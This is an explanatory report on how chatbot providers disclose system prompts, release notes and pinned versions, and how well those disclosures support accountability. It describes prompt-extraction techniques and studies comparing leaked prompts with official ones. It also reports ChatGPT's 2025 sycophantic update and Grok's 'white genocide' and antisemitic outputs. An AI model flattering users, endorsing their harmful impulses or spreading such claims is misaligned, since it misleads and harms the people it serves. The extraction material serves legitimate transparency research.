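# Published system prompts, release notes and pinned model versions as accountability measures for AI chatbots

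## What decides how a chatbot behaves, and which parts do companies disclose?

An AI chatbot is a program that answers messages with text from a large language model, a neural network that writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. The companies that run chatbots, called providers, keep changing them after release. A chatbot can keep the same name for a year while its provider retrains the model, rewrites its instructions and replaces the hardware it runs on, and the chat window may not show any of these changes.

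Providers disclose part of what decides a chatbot's behavior in three ways. Some publish the system prompt, the instructions they place before the user's first message. Some issue release notes, a dated public list of changes. Some let software developers pin a model version by calling a fixed snapshot by name, so that the model changes only when the developer chooses. Each of these covers only some of the parts that shape an answer.

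### The path of one message

When someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines can be taken together, training has already determined much of the answer. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it learned, change only if the provider retrains it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models. Engineers take a pre-trained base model, fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then run reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and is adjusted to favour the kind that score highly. Further training of this sort on an existing model is called a post-training update. OpenAI released five major ones for GPT-4o in about a year without changing the model's name. Updates take a good deal of training and testing to prepare, but they are quick to release. OpenAI rolled out the April 2025 update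 over two days and reversed it in about 24 hours.

The provider's software puts a system prompt in front of the user's message. The part that sets general behaviour, excluding the blocks for tools and features, is the core system prompt. It is ordinary prose in a file, and an employee with the right access can change it in minutes. When the April 2025 update to ChatGPT went wrong, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday night as a stopgap and began restoring the old weights on Monday. Small edits can have measurable effects. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write even less between steps. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent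 Claude Code quality reports*. The company removed the instruction four days after adding it.

Tool descriptions follow the core prompt and tell the model that it can search the web, run code or consult stored memories, and how to do so. The provider can edit them as quickly as the core prompt, and the set depends on which features the user has switched on. They can also contain rules of conduct. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026), a programmer who archives Claude's published prompts, reported asking Claude Fable 5.1 about its tool for ending abusive conversations, which the published prompt had stopped mentioning. The model described a detailed procedure and attributed it to a separate block outside the published text. A model's account of its own input is weak evidence, but Anthropic confirms in *System prompts*, the index to its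 published prompts, that some prompt text is unpublished. For each current model, it publishes only one version of the core prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off.

The app may also add what it has stored about the user from earlier chats, along with text it fetches for this one, such as search results, the user's files or material from connected services. The user can change this layer, and so can anyone who edits a web page that a search returns. The provider sets the defaults. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, memory is on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans and off for organisations. Two people can therefore send identical words and get different answers even though the company has changed nothing, which makes a suspected change harder to investigate. OpenAI found that memory made the flattery worse in some GPT-4o conversations, though it had no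 evidence of a broad effect.

In some products, a router then chooses which model will answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes one that chooses based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and explicit requests to think hard, with a smaller model taking over once the user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI continuously trains this router on signals such as users switching models by hand, so its choices can drift without anyone deciding on a particular change. OpenAI also makes deliberate changes quickly. In September 2025 it was testing a system that could move sensitive or emotional messages to a different model, one message at a time, according to a post by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). By December the company had removed the automatic router for free users and $5 subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router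 rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests or outputs, can override the choice of model, as Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company runs them on every request to Claude Opus 5. They check everything the model takes in, so a stored memory or a search result can trigger one even if the user's question was harmless. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a flagged request about penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system) may go to the older Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic adjusts the classifiers without retraining the model they guard. It also considers how much it trusts an account, so two customers who ask the same question may well be treated differently.

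The last part is the serving stack, the hardware and software that run the model and turn its output into an answer. At each step the model produces probabilities for the next token, and sampling code picks one. Engineers change the serving stack in routine deployments, sometimes with unintended effects. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces poor answers in August and September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. The weights and system prompt stayed the same throughout. One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a load-balancing change. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the third could remove the most probable token from the candidates.

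### The app and the API

A consumer app sets all of this up for the user. Software developers mostly skip the app and use an API, the interface through which their own programs send requests to a model. They write the system prompt, choose the tools and name the model themselves, and Anthropic's published prompts do not apply. OpenAI gave developers direct access to its GPT-5 reasoning models, without a router. The classifiers still run on the API, but when they trigger a block, the developer's program receives a refusal, and under Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* the developer is responsible for setting up a retry on another model.

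The app and the API can therefore differ under the same model name. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but did not change the API, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 had three causes, all in the product around the model: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and the word limit described above. None of these would have affected a developer who called the same models through the API.

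It is much easier to run thousands of trials through the API, but an auditor who does so may be testing something that consumers never use. Anthropic found in its own tests of Opus 5 that the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with the API without a system prompt. An edit to that prompt could also make the app less safe, and an API test would miss the change.

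Developers can pin a model version through an API, but consumers have no real equivalent. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to not updating the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around it can change. ChatGPT users can pick an older version from a menu, as The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* describes, but the model behind a name can still change. OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and kept the name.

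The table sets the three disclosures against the layers.

| Layer | Published system prompt (app) | Release notes (app and API) | Pinned version (API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | No | Yes, if the provider announces the update | Fixed |
| Core system prompt | Yes, though perhaps only one version | Sometimes, as a description | The developer writes it |
| Tool descriptions | Anthropic leaves them out | New features, seldom the wording | The developer writes those for their own tools |
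| Memory and retrieved text | No | New features and defaults | The developer supplies it |
| Router | No | Some changes | The developer names the model |
| Safety classifiers | No | Some changes | Can change |
| Serving stack | No | Rarely; some faults come out afterwards | Can change |

Of the three measures, release notes can cover the most, since a provider can write an entry about any layer. They also depend most on the provider's judgement of what users need to know. On 22 January 2026, for example, OpenAI recorded a system prompt update that made GPT-5.2 Instant "more conversational". The entry describes the intended effect but does not include the text of the prompt.

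### How the disclosures came about

Companies opened up partly in response to embarrassments, but some disclosure came earlier. Anthropic began publishing its system prompts before the incidents of 2025. Amanda Askell, an Anthropic researcher, went through Claude's system prompt in public in March 2024. On 26 August 2024 the company began posting prompts for three models, each dated 12 July (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*). Alex Albert, its head of developer relations, said Anthropic would log changes to them, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* notes that he gave no reason for the decision to publish. Pinning also predates the incidents. By January 2025 Anthropic's *Models overview* promised developers that each update would go to a new model version, so that their existing work would not break. The promise was about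 product stability, with no mention of accountability.

By 25 April 2025, ChatGPT had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses after an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI had not proactively announced. The company later promised to communicate even subtle updates and responded with better release notes, but it did not start publishing its system prompts. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still recorded no transparency about the prompts for OpenAI's most advanced systems.

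At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X, Musk's social network. Grok then began inserting claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball salaries and the name of a streaming service. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the edit was unauthorised and had bypassed its review of prompt changes. The company reversed the edit, promised tighter checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. It did not disclose the employee's name or the wording of the edit.

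xAI had been here before. In February 2025 Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation, and a co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls. Publication followed the May episode. So "response to incidents" describes xAI's prompts and OpenAI's promise about release notes fairly well, and does not describe Anthropic's prompts or pinning. The difference has a practical side: a measure that a company adopted for some other purpose may still work as a check, but there is less reason to expect it to hold what an investigator would need.

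### A test for accountability

A disclosure supports accountability if it helps someone (such as a user, developer, journalist or regulator) notice a change, trace its cause and obtain a correction. This test is deliberately modest, since a disclosure only has to help. A measure can do well on one part of it and badly on another.

A change is hard to notice when it is mild or affects few people. Users began complaining about Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Tracing a change means working out which layer caused the symptom. In April 2025 anyone could see that ChatGPT had turned sycophantic, but new weights, a new prompt and a new use of memory would all have looked much the same from the chat window. The provider can correct a problem by reversing the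 change, or a customer can avoid it by staying on a pinned version for as long as the provider keeps that version running.

The Grok edit shows that noticing, tracing and reversing a change can require different things. People noticed the edit without any disclosure because the replies were public and absurd. Only xAI could reverse it. A published prompt could have helped outsiders trace the replies to the offending instruction before the company explained itself, but only if the published copy matched the one running in production.

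## Who publishes system prompts, and what can be read in them?

Among the large providers, Anthropic and xAI have published the system prompts of their consumer chatbots. Anthropic keeps adding to its archive, while xAI seems to have stopped updating its copy in late 2025. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the main Chinese developers do not publish their chatbot prompts, although some companies release the prompts of their programming tools as part of the source code.

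### Consumer chatbots

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, compared eight providers. It found that Anthropic and xAI published system prompts, but found no transparency about the frontier systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024. Each model now has its own page, and some pages hold several dated prompts because Anthropic also edits the instructions of models already in service. By November 2025, it had posted three versions each for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Users are least likely to suspect these edits, since the name in the model menu stays the same. The archive covers Claude's website and apps but, as Willison complains, not Claude Code or Claude Cowork, an agent for office work.

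The sources on xAI conflict. On 18 April 2026 Willison, in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its user-facing chat systems. He had written about xAI's GitHub repository the previous July and doesn't say why he left it out, but the reason is probably that it hadn't been updated recently. At the end of May 2026 *grok-prompts*, a page about the repository on the third-party tracker SourcePulse, listed the last commit (a recorded change to the files) as six months old, which dates it to around November 2025. The same page describes the repository as "actively updated", which is hard to reconcile with that date.

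The prompts that the Future of Life Institute listed were for Grok 3, Grok 4, the reply bot on X and a feature that explains posts. By August 2026 xAI was offering Grok 4.6 through several cloud services, according to the news list on xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0* page. Unless xAI has resumed publishing since May, anyone who opens the repository in late 2026 will find instructions for earlier versions of Grok. Willison's sentence is therefore wrong if "publish" means having put prompts online at some point, but about right if it means keeping them current, which is what matters to someone investigating a present-day Grok answer.

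The repository was useful while xAI maintained it. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI changed the prompt and posted the edit on GitHub, including a new sentence telling the model to reason independently of Musk's and xAI's stated beliefs. But Willison pointed out at the time, in *13 posts tagged “xai”*, that the company copied its prompts to GitHub by hand. A passage that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts that month was missing from the published history.

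For the other chatbots, outsiders rely on prompt extraction, in which they get a deployed model to reveal its system prompt in its answers. When OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, it said the feature ran on custom system instructions written with teachers. It described the aims of the instructions but didn't publish the text. Willison's *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* include the text, which he obtained by asking ChatGPT for it in several ways and getting the same answer each time. That consistency is a reasonable sign that the text was real, but it doesn't show when the instructions took effect or commit OpenAI to publishing the next version.

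In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) merged four collections of system prompts compiled by volunteers in June and July 2026 to get 407 prompts from 62 vendors. They could mark 31 as official, all from Anthropic's archive, and found no comparable dated archive from any other vendor in the four collections. They could not verify whether the other 376 were faithful, complete or correctly dated.

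### Coding agents

For programming tools, the situation is almost the reverse. A coding agent works on a developer's own computer, where it edits files and runs commands, and it calls a model through the API. It has to send the model its instructions, so if the agent is open source, anyone can find them in the code.

OpenAI's Codex is the clearest case. OpenAI publishes no prompt for ChatGPT, but readers of the Codex code could see in April 2026 that its base instructions for GPT-5.5 banned any mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless plainly relevant. A new Codex feature keeps the agent working until it judges a goal met or runs out of its token budget. Willison also found that this feature seemed to consist mainly of two prompt files, which anyone can read to learn how it behaves.

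xAI opened the code of its agent, Grok Build, in July 2026, a day after an outcry over its uploading users' whole directories to the company's cloud storage. According to Willison, in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (2026), xAI had by then disabled the uploads. The release includes the main prompt and another for subagents, the helpers to which the agent hands parts of a job. The subagent prompt forbids revealing its contents, an odd instruction to find in a public file. xAI published everything in a single commit, so nobody can see what the prompts were before the outcry.

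Mistral, a French developer, released its open-source Vibe agent in December 2025 with the main prompts in separate Markdown (lightly formatted text) files. Google's Gemini CLI and the Chinese-made Kimi CLI are also open source. Claude Code is closed, and Willison had to intercept its prompt to read it in October 2025. Ecosyste.ms' *claude-code-changelog* page describes an unofficial project that saves Claude Code's prompt files for each release so that readers can compare any two. Flavio reports in *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, citing Anthropic's own article, that the company cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for the Claude 5 models and saw no clear drop on its coding tests. The official archive does not show such changes to Claude Code, though anyone who compared two of its entries would have seen a cut of that size to the claude.ai prompt.

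| Provider | Consumer chatbot prompt | Coding agent prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dated archive from July 2024, still growing | Closed (Claude Code), though outsiders extract it |
| xAI | GitHub repository, last known update around November 2025 | Open since July 2026 (Grok Build), with no earlier history |
| OpenAI | None | Open (Codex) |
| Google | None | Open (Gemini CLI) |

Open code still shows only what the program on the developer's machine sends, and the provider can add text once the request arrives. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API, without supplying it, and got the right answer. He got it again after adding his own system prompt, so OpenAI was evidently passing the model at least the date in text he could not see. By contrast, xAI had published the prefix it adds to API requests for some Grok models.

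### What the prompts contain

Flavio, a software developer, read all 29 versions of the system prompts in Anthropic's archive. The earliest, for Claude Haiku 3, is about 114 words long and covers little beyond the model's identity, the date and how detailed its answers should be. The prompt for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, has about 3,200 words, although it is shorter than those of the two Opus models before it. A recent prompt is part product manual and part style guide, with long passages on subjects such as child safety, weapons, self-harm and eating disorders.

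A system prompt can also contain news about the company itself. The Opus 5 prompt includes a notice that access to newer Claude models was suspended over export controls and later restored. In the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic instructs the model to confirm the suspension if someone asks, and otherwise to treat the controls like any other political topic, without offering opinions. A provider could also use a system prompt to make its chatbot deny or play down an embarrassing event. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders check for that, at least in the part they can see.

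Much of the rest seems meant to correct the model's earlier faults. Willison, in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), compares these rules to warning signs, each of which suggests that somebody once did the foolish thing it forbids. Readers can therefore use a prompt as a rough guide to a model's past faults as its maker saw them, but they can learn little from it about faults that Anthropic fixed through training or has not noticed.

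### Turning an archive into a version history

To see what Anthropic changed in a prompt, a reader needs the previous version and a way to compare the two. Willison built a tool for this in April 2026 and a better one in September. Anthropic's documentation site returns any page as plain Markdown if the reader adds ".md" to the address, so a script can download the prompts and split them by model and date. The script then saves them in Git, the program software teams use to record successive versions of their files, with one file for each model family and commits back-dated to the dates on Anthropic's pages. GitHub can then display a diff, which shows exactly which words were added or removed between any two versions. Separate files for each model make it easier to see edits made while the model's name stayed the same.

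The system checks for new prompts once a day and sends each diff to GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, for a short summary of the interesting changes. Willison chose Luna mainly because he does not trust Claude to summarise its own system prompts, and partly because Luna was cheap. He let Claude write the code and Luna's instructions.

The dates in this history come from Anthropic, so the history is only as accurate as the company's pages. Willison noted in 2025 that Anthropic had added a passage about rude users to Haiku 4.5's prompt on 19 November. His description of the Haiku 4.5 page in September 2026 mentions prompts from October 2025 and January 2026 but none from November. He may have skipped an entry, or Anthropic may have removed or redated one. Copies that outsiders save at the time would settle questions like this.

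Patsakis and colleagues measured how much the official prompts change between releases. Across 12 dated releases for Claude's mid-sized Sonnet models, they counted an average of 1,319 words added or removed at each of the 11 steps from one prompt to the next. A step can be a prompt for a new model or a revision for an existing one. The average net growth was 362 words per step, with roughly 840 words added and 480 removed. Across nine releases for the larger Opus models, an average of 1,424 words were added or removed per step, and the average net growth was 585 words.

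These averages probably overstate how much was really rewritten. The method counts a replaced word twice, once as a removal and once as an addition. One Sonnet 3.5 entry from November 2024 also contains two similar sets of instructions, one for text chats and one for chats with images, which brought it to 4,112 words by Flavio's count. Even taken at face value, 1,300 changed words take a person only a few minutes to read, and journalists and hobbyists do read them. Leaked prompts are much harder to use this way. A chain of leaked Claude prompts showed more than ten times the turnover of the official ones, and Patsakis and colleagues attribute this to instability in the leaks rather than changes in the product.

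### One change in detail: Claude Fable 5 to 5.1

Anthropic dates the prompt for Claude Fable 5 to 9 June 2026 and that of its successor, Fable 5.1, to 1 September. Both texts are available in English on foreign-language pages of its documentation, *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). In its release note for 1 September, Anthropic announces the new model but does not mention its instructions. Readers can compare the two published prompts to see exactly what changed, but neither page gives reasons for any edit.

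Many of the edits concern style. Anthropic relaxed a strict rule against bullet points, asked for shorter answers and dropped a limit of one question per response. Other edits concern safety. The new prompt bars the model from telling someone that self-harm works or helps, even if the person says so first. On illegal drugs, the model is still not allowed to give doses, but it can now send people to three outside harm-reduction sites. Willison ran a script over the earlier prompts and found that none had included a web address outside Anthropic's own sites.

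The longest addition is about copyright. Fable 5.1 must not reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books and articles, even in part. After refusing a request, it must also refuse reworded versions for the rest of the conversation. Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt. A second new passage forbids drawing known characters, logos and cover art, including with code, and gives the example of a parent who wants a blue hedgehog on a birthday banner. Willison entered the parent's request and received the example's reply almost word for word, including the offer of a skateboarding axolotl as a substitute. This is decent evidence that the passage was in use in the app he was using.

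News had broken only days earlier that two music publishers, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, were suing Anthropic for training on databases of lyrics. Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence. He may well be right, but the diff shows only when the rule entered the published core prompt. The published Fable 5 prompt has no rule on lyrics, but the unpublished parts may have had one. Copyright was already the most common legal theme in the mostly leaked prompts that Patsakis and colleagues had gathered by mid-July, and about three-quarters of the legal terms they counted were in Anthropic's prompts. So Anthropic was probably giving its models some instructions about copyright before the lawsuit made the news. The lawsuit could still explain why it added this rule to the core prompt when it did.

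The conversation-ending rule is a similar case. Under the June prompt, Claude could use a tool to end a chat with an abusive user after a single warning. The September prompt doesn't mention the tool and instructs the model to stay steady and not become submissive. Fable 5.1 described to Willison an unpublished procedure that still allows the model to end a chat, but requires several attempts to redirect the conversation before any warning. If this account is right, Anthropic moved the rule out of the published prompt and softened it, but someone who had only the two published texts would conclude that Anthropic had removed the option.

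The deletion most obviously relevant to users' welfare is a paragraph about dependency. In June, Anthropic told Claude not to foster over-reliance on itself, not to thank people merely for reaching out, and never to ask them to keep talking. It also reminded Claude that some people need encouragement to find other sources of support. The September prompt omits this paragraph, but another part still includes a rule that Claude must not ask users to stay if they want to end the conversation.

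Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, said he would love to see the data behind this deletion. At best, he thought, the old paragraph had made Claude end conversations too abruptly. At worst, it had reduced use and hurt retention. Alternatively, Anthropic may have trained the behaviour into the model and no longer needed the reminder, regarded part of the paragraph as a duplicate of the surviving rule, or moved the text to an unpublished block, as it apparently did with the conversation-ending procedure. The published texts are consistent with all of these explanations.

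Some removals are easier to explain because there is other evidence. The Opus 4.6 prompt stated that Donald Trump was the current US president, since the model otherwise tended to deny it. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, and Willison's explanation that the newer model no longer needed to be told is convincing. He made the same guess about a rule against the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", which disappeared in the same update. Anthropic later put that rule back for Fable 5.1, which counts against his guess. Breunig, who compared only Fable 5 with 5.1, took the restored rule for a new quick fix.

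Breunig had made a bolder inference in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025), where he called a new instruction against flattery in Claude Sonnet 4's prompt "clearly inspired" by ChatGPT's sycophancy episode a month earlier. He thought the episode had come too late for Anthropic to address in training. The dates fit, as they do with the lyrics lawsuit, but Anthropic could have written the same instruction after seeing flattery in its own tests.

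## Do published system prompts match those in production?

Anthropic says its published system prompts match those in production only in some chats. According to the index page of its archive, as of 29 November 2026, it publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, and only some chats with web search turned off use that version. All other chats, including every chat with web search on, use versions that Anthropic does not publish.

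A person who turns search off may still not get the published prompt, because the statement covers only some chats without search. Anthropic doesn't say how many versions of the prompt there are or what share of conversations use each. The unpublished versions may differ from the published one by a few sentences about search, or by much more.

Anthropic probably added the statement in the month after 27 October, since the versions of the page online on 26 May 2026 and 27 October both lack it. In the introductions to both versions, Anthropic wrote that Claude's website and apps use "a system prompt", which it updates periodically, so most readers would have taken the text below to be the prompt for every chat. When Anthropic published the first prompts in August 2024, Willison noted a promise to update the page to reflect future changes. The November wording narrows that promise, since Anthropic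 can now edit the prompt for chats with search on without updating the page.

The published text looks like a version for chats without search. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is an Indonesian-language page that gives the prompt in English. In the entry dated 9 November, Anthropic tells the model to suggest turning on web search when its knowledge may be out of date, which makes sense only if search is off. But a passage on children's medicines covers both cases. The model should look up the product's label if it can search, and should not give a dose from memory if it can't. Anthropic seems to write some of the core text for several versions, so the unpublished versions probably share much of it.

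### What the published text leaves out

Anthropic also leaves tool descriptions and feature-specific blocks out of its published prompts. Besides the block on ending conversations, Fable 5.1 listed several others for Willison, including notes on memory, tools for searching past chats, rules for web search and citations, and instructions for creating files.

The official text supports this list, although the model could have invented some of it. In the Opus 4.7 prompt, Anthropic names web search, file creation, memory and past-chat search as features that users can turn on and off, but says little about how the model should operate them. Anthropic also instructs Claude in that prompt to call a tool named tool_search before concluding that it lacks a capability. The tool's description must be somewhere in the model's input, but it is not on the published page.

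Anthropic can also add unpublished text during a conversation. The Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 prompts both list six reminders and warnings that Anthropic may send to Claude when a classifier fires or some other condition is met. Their names suggest that they concern images, cybersecurity, ethics, intellectual property, long conversations and the system in general. Anthropic publishes the names but not the wording, so readers can't check the prompt's assurance to Claude that no genuine reminder will loosen its restrictions. If Claude becomes more guarded partway through a chat, one of these reminders may be the cause.

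### How outsiders check a prompt

Outsiders usually check a published prompt by extracting the deployed one in several separate sessions and comparing the text that recurs with the official version. Recurring text is more likely to be copied from the model's input, because a made-up prompt should vary from session to session.

Agreement between sessions is useful evidence, but the same model may omit or shorten the same passage every time. Once a prompt is public, the model may also repeat the public copy instead of its actual prompt. In July 2025 a user of xAI's Grok 4 Heavy reported that the model would not show its prompt, though it sometimes began to print parts of it. Willison first thought this was a deliberate block. He then added that it might be a display fault, and later that the model might have been searching the web and finding the prompt for the ordinary Grok 4. He could not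 tell which explanation was right.

Turning search off removes that risk, but with Claude it also makes the chat more likely to use the published version of the system prompt. A tester who does this may therefore find a good match and learn nothing about the versions Anthropic doesn't publish.

Testers can also look for a passage's effects. In August 2025 Tommy Hughes extracted what seemed to be a hidden prompt that OpenAI attaches to GPT-5 in the API. It set the model's "oververbosity", an unusual word for the length of its answers, to 3 out of 10. Willison could not confirm the text, but he found the same phrase in earlier leaks from ChatGPT. When he asked GPT-5 for its current oververbosity, it answered about 3 out of 10. He had supplied the word but not the number, and he suspected that the leak was accurate. His blue hedgehog test on Fable 5.1 applied the same idea to an official text.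 Tests like these can confirm that one passage is in use, but they don't check the rest of the prompt.

A prompt is far easier to check when it is inside software on the user's own computer. Piebald, a software team, keeps a list of the prompts in Claude Code and updates it within minutes of each release. By June 2026 the list had grown to 515 prompts, with a record of changes across 216 versions. Nobody can do the same for the Claude website, because the text Anthropic adds there stays on the company's servers unless the model repeats it.

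The people who post extracted prompts may also alter them. Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt*, quotes the collector Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who had uploaded many files while trying to make an extracted Claude prompt "human-readable". Johnson said one of them was closest to the original. He runs the largest of the four collections that Patsakis and colleagues merged. Differences between a leaked prompt and the official one may therefore come from the collector's edits.

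### Five Claude prompts, published and leaked

In a September 2026 study, Patsakis and colleagues used Anthropic's archive to test the leaked prompts in those collections. They had both an official prompt and a leaked one for five Claude models.

| Model | Official text found in the leak | Official prompt (words) | Leaked prompt (words) | Leaked length as a multiple of official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
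| Opus 4.8 | 94% | 3,344 | 24,784 | 7.4 |
| Fable 5 | 88% | 2,677 | 17,501 | 6.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 86% | 2,819 | 14,190 | 5.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 76% | 3,678 | 21,177 | 5.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 2,882 | 23,425 | 8.1 |
| Mean | 76% | 3,080 | 20,215 | 6.6 |

The percentages in the second column show containment, which is the share of five-word runs in the official prompt that appear word for word in the leaked one. A passage of 20 words has 16 such runs, because the last one starts at the sixteenth word. Changing one word in the middle alters the five runs that include it, so containment falls to 11 of 16, or 69%, although 19 of the 20 words are the same.

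A score of 76% can therefore have very different causes. The official Opus 4.7 prompt has about 3,670 runs, and about 880 of them are missing from the leak. About 180 single-word changes scattered through the text would be enough to cause that, though they would affect only 5% of the words. This would suggest light editing by a collector or by Anthropic. The absence of one continuous stretch of nearly 900 words would have the same effect on the score, but would suggest a different version of the prompt.

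The mismatch for Sonnet 4.6 is harder to explain by light editing, because scattered changes would have had to alter about one word in eight to bring containment down to 38%. The published and extracted prompts may come from different dates or versions, or the extraction may have been inaccurate. Patsakis and colleagues flag the pair as an outlier but do not settle on a cause.

For the other four pairs, the result is decent evidence that the published core is close to the text Claude receives, but much weaker evidence about the additional 17,000 or so words in the average leak. Containment measures only how much of the official text appears in the leaked file, so a collector could add any amount of invented material without lowering the score. Some additional text must exist, since a model can't use its tools without descriptions of them, but the score doesn't show whether the leaked wording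 is exact. A high score may also be partly circular, because Johnson's collection stores Anthropic's official prompts alongside the leaked ones, and anyone piecing together a garbled extraction could have consulted them.

The researchers also sorted the text by function. On average, safety rules make up 34.5% of the words in the official prompts and 8.9% in the leaked ones, while instructions about tools and protocols make up 17.1% in the official prompts and 57.2% in the leaked ones. They conclude that the official prompts look more safety-focused than the leaked ones.

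Safety rules make up a larger share of the official prompts, but the leaked files contain more safety text in total. Multiplying the percentages by the average lengths gives about 1,060 words of safety rules in an official prompt and 1,800 in a leaked one. Someone who reads only the published prompt gets an exaggerated idea of the share of Claude's instructions that concern safety, and may also miss several hundred words of safety rules, perhaps attached to particular tools.

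These figures depend on a crude classifier that assigns each paragraph to one category by matching vocabulary, so a paragraph about using a search tool safely counts entirely as safety or entirely as tools. In a check, it was right on 35 of 48 blocks of text, and on four of six in each of those two categories. A program scored the check by keywords, with no independent human coder. The fall from 34.5% to 8.9% is large enough that there probably was a real decrease, but the exact percentages, and any word counts worked out from them, are rough.

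The unverified leaks are a bigger weakness, since 341 of the 407 files had no corroborating near-duplicate in another collection. The official texts also contain an unexplained discrepancy, because Patsakis and colleagues describe their official archive as ending on 28 May 2026, but Anthropic dates the Fable 5 prompt to 9 June. All five pairs come from one company, so they can't show how closely another provider's published prompts would match those in production.

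Anthropic's November statement offers an explanation, which the researchers did not have, for some of the mismatch. A prompt leaked from a chat with search on would come from one of the unpublished versions. Some evidence suggests that such versions existed by the spring. *Claude Opus 4.7*, posted by the pseudonymous GitHub user elvec1o, contains an extracted prompt with the date 17 April 2026 in its text. The prompt's behaviour section opens with a block named search_first, and has another, tool_discovery, just before the passage on the model's knowledge cutoff. The official Opus 4.7 prompt, dated one day earlier, has neither block. If the leak is real, Anthropic was running at least two versions about seven months before it said so on the page. Extra blocks would not reduce containment, but rewriting passages for search, such as the advice to turn it on, would.

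### A check against xAI's official prompt

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for xAI in *Just Ask*. They built an automated agent that questions a model about its instructions, and tested it on 41 models in January 2026. For one of these, Grok 4.1 Fast, they could compare the prompt the agent recovered with the one xAI had posted on GitHub. The similarity was 0.89, where identical texts score 1. The agent correctly recovered a tag that marks off the policy section, the principle of "maximal truthfulness" and some product information about subscriptions and the API.

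To get this score, a separate model converts each text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program measures how similar the two lists are. A good paraphrase therefore scores highly, which suits a method that mostly recovers descriptions of a prompt. But the score can't show whether the official copy is missing a sentence, or whether a "may" in one text is a "must" in the other. A single added sentence can matter a great deal and would probably barely change the score. To judge how good 0.89 is, readers would also want to know how an outdated Grok prompt, or another company's prompt, scores against the same text.

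Most of the other models had no official prompt to compare with. For these, Zheng and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the results of repeated attempts, and of different methods, had an average similarity of at least 0.7. They argue that consistent answers are likely to reflect a real prompt, but they acknowledge that this test measures agreement and not accuracy. They also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many providers' APIs. The Grok result is some evidence that xAI's official text resembled what the model received through OpenRouter, but it is little evidence about the Grok app or the reply bot on X, where the earlier trouble had occurred.

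### The line missing from Grok's history

In July 2025 Grok began to produce antisemitic remarks and call itself "MechaHitler". xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts since May, so outsiders could check them for a cause. Willison's best guess was a pair of published instructions that told Grok to assume subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

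A few days later xAI published an account blaming a different set of instructions, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison searched the repository's history for that text and did not find it. If xAI's account is right, a careful reader of the published record had blamed the wrong lines. An incomplete record can mislead readers more than no record would, because it can contain a plausible cause and no sign that anything is missing.

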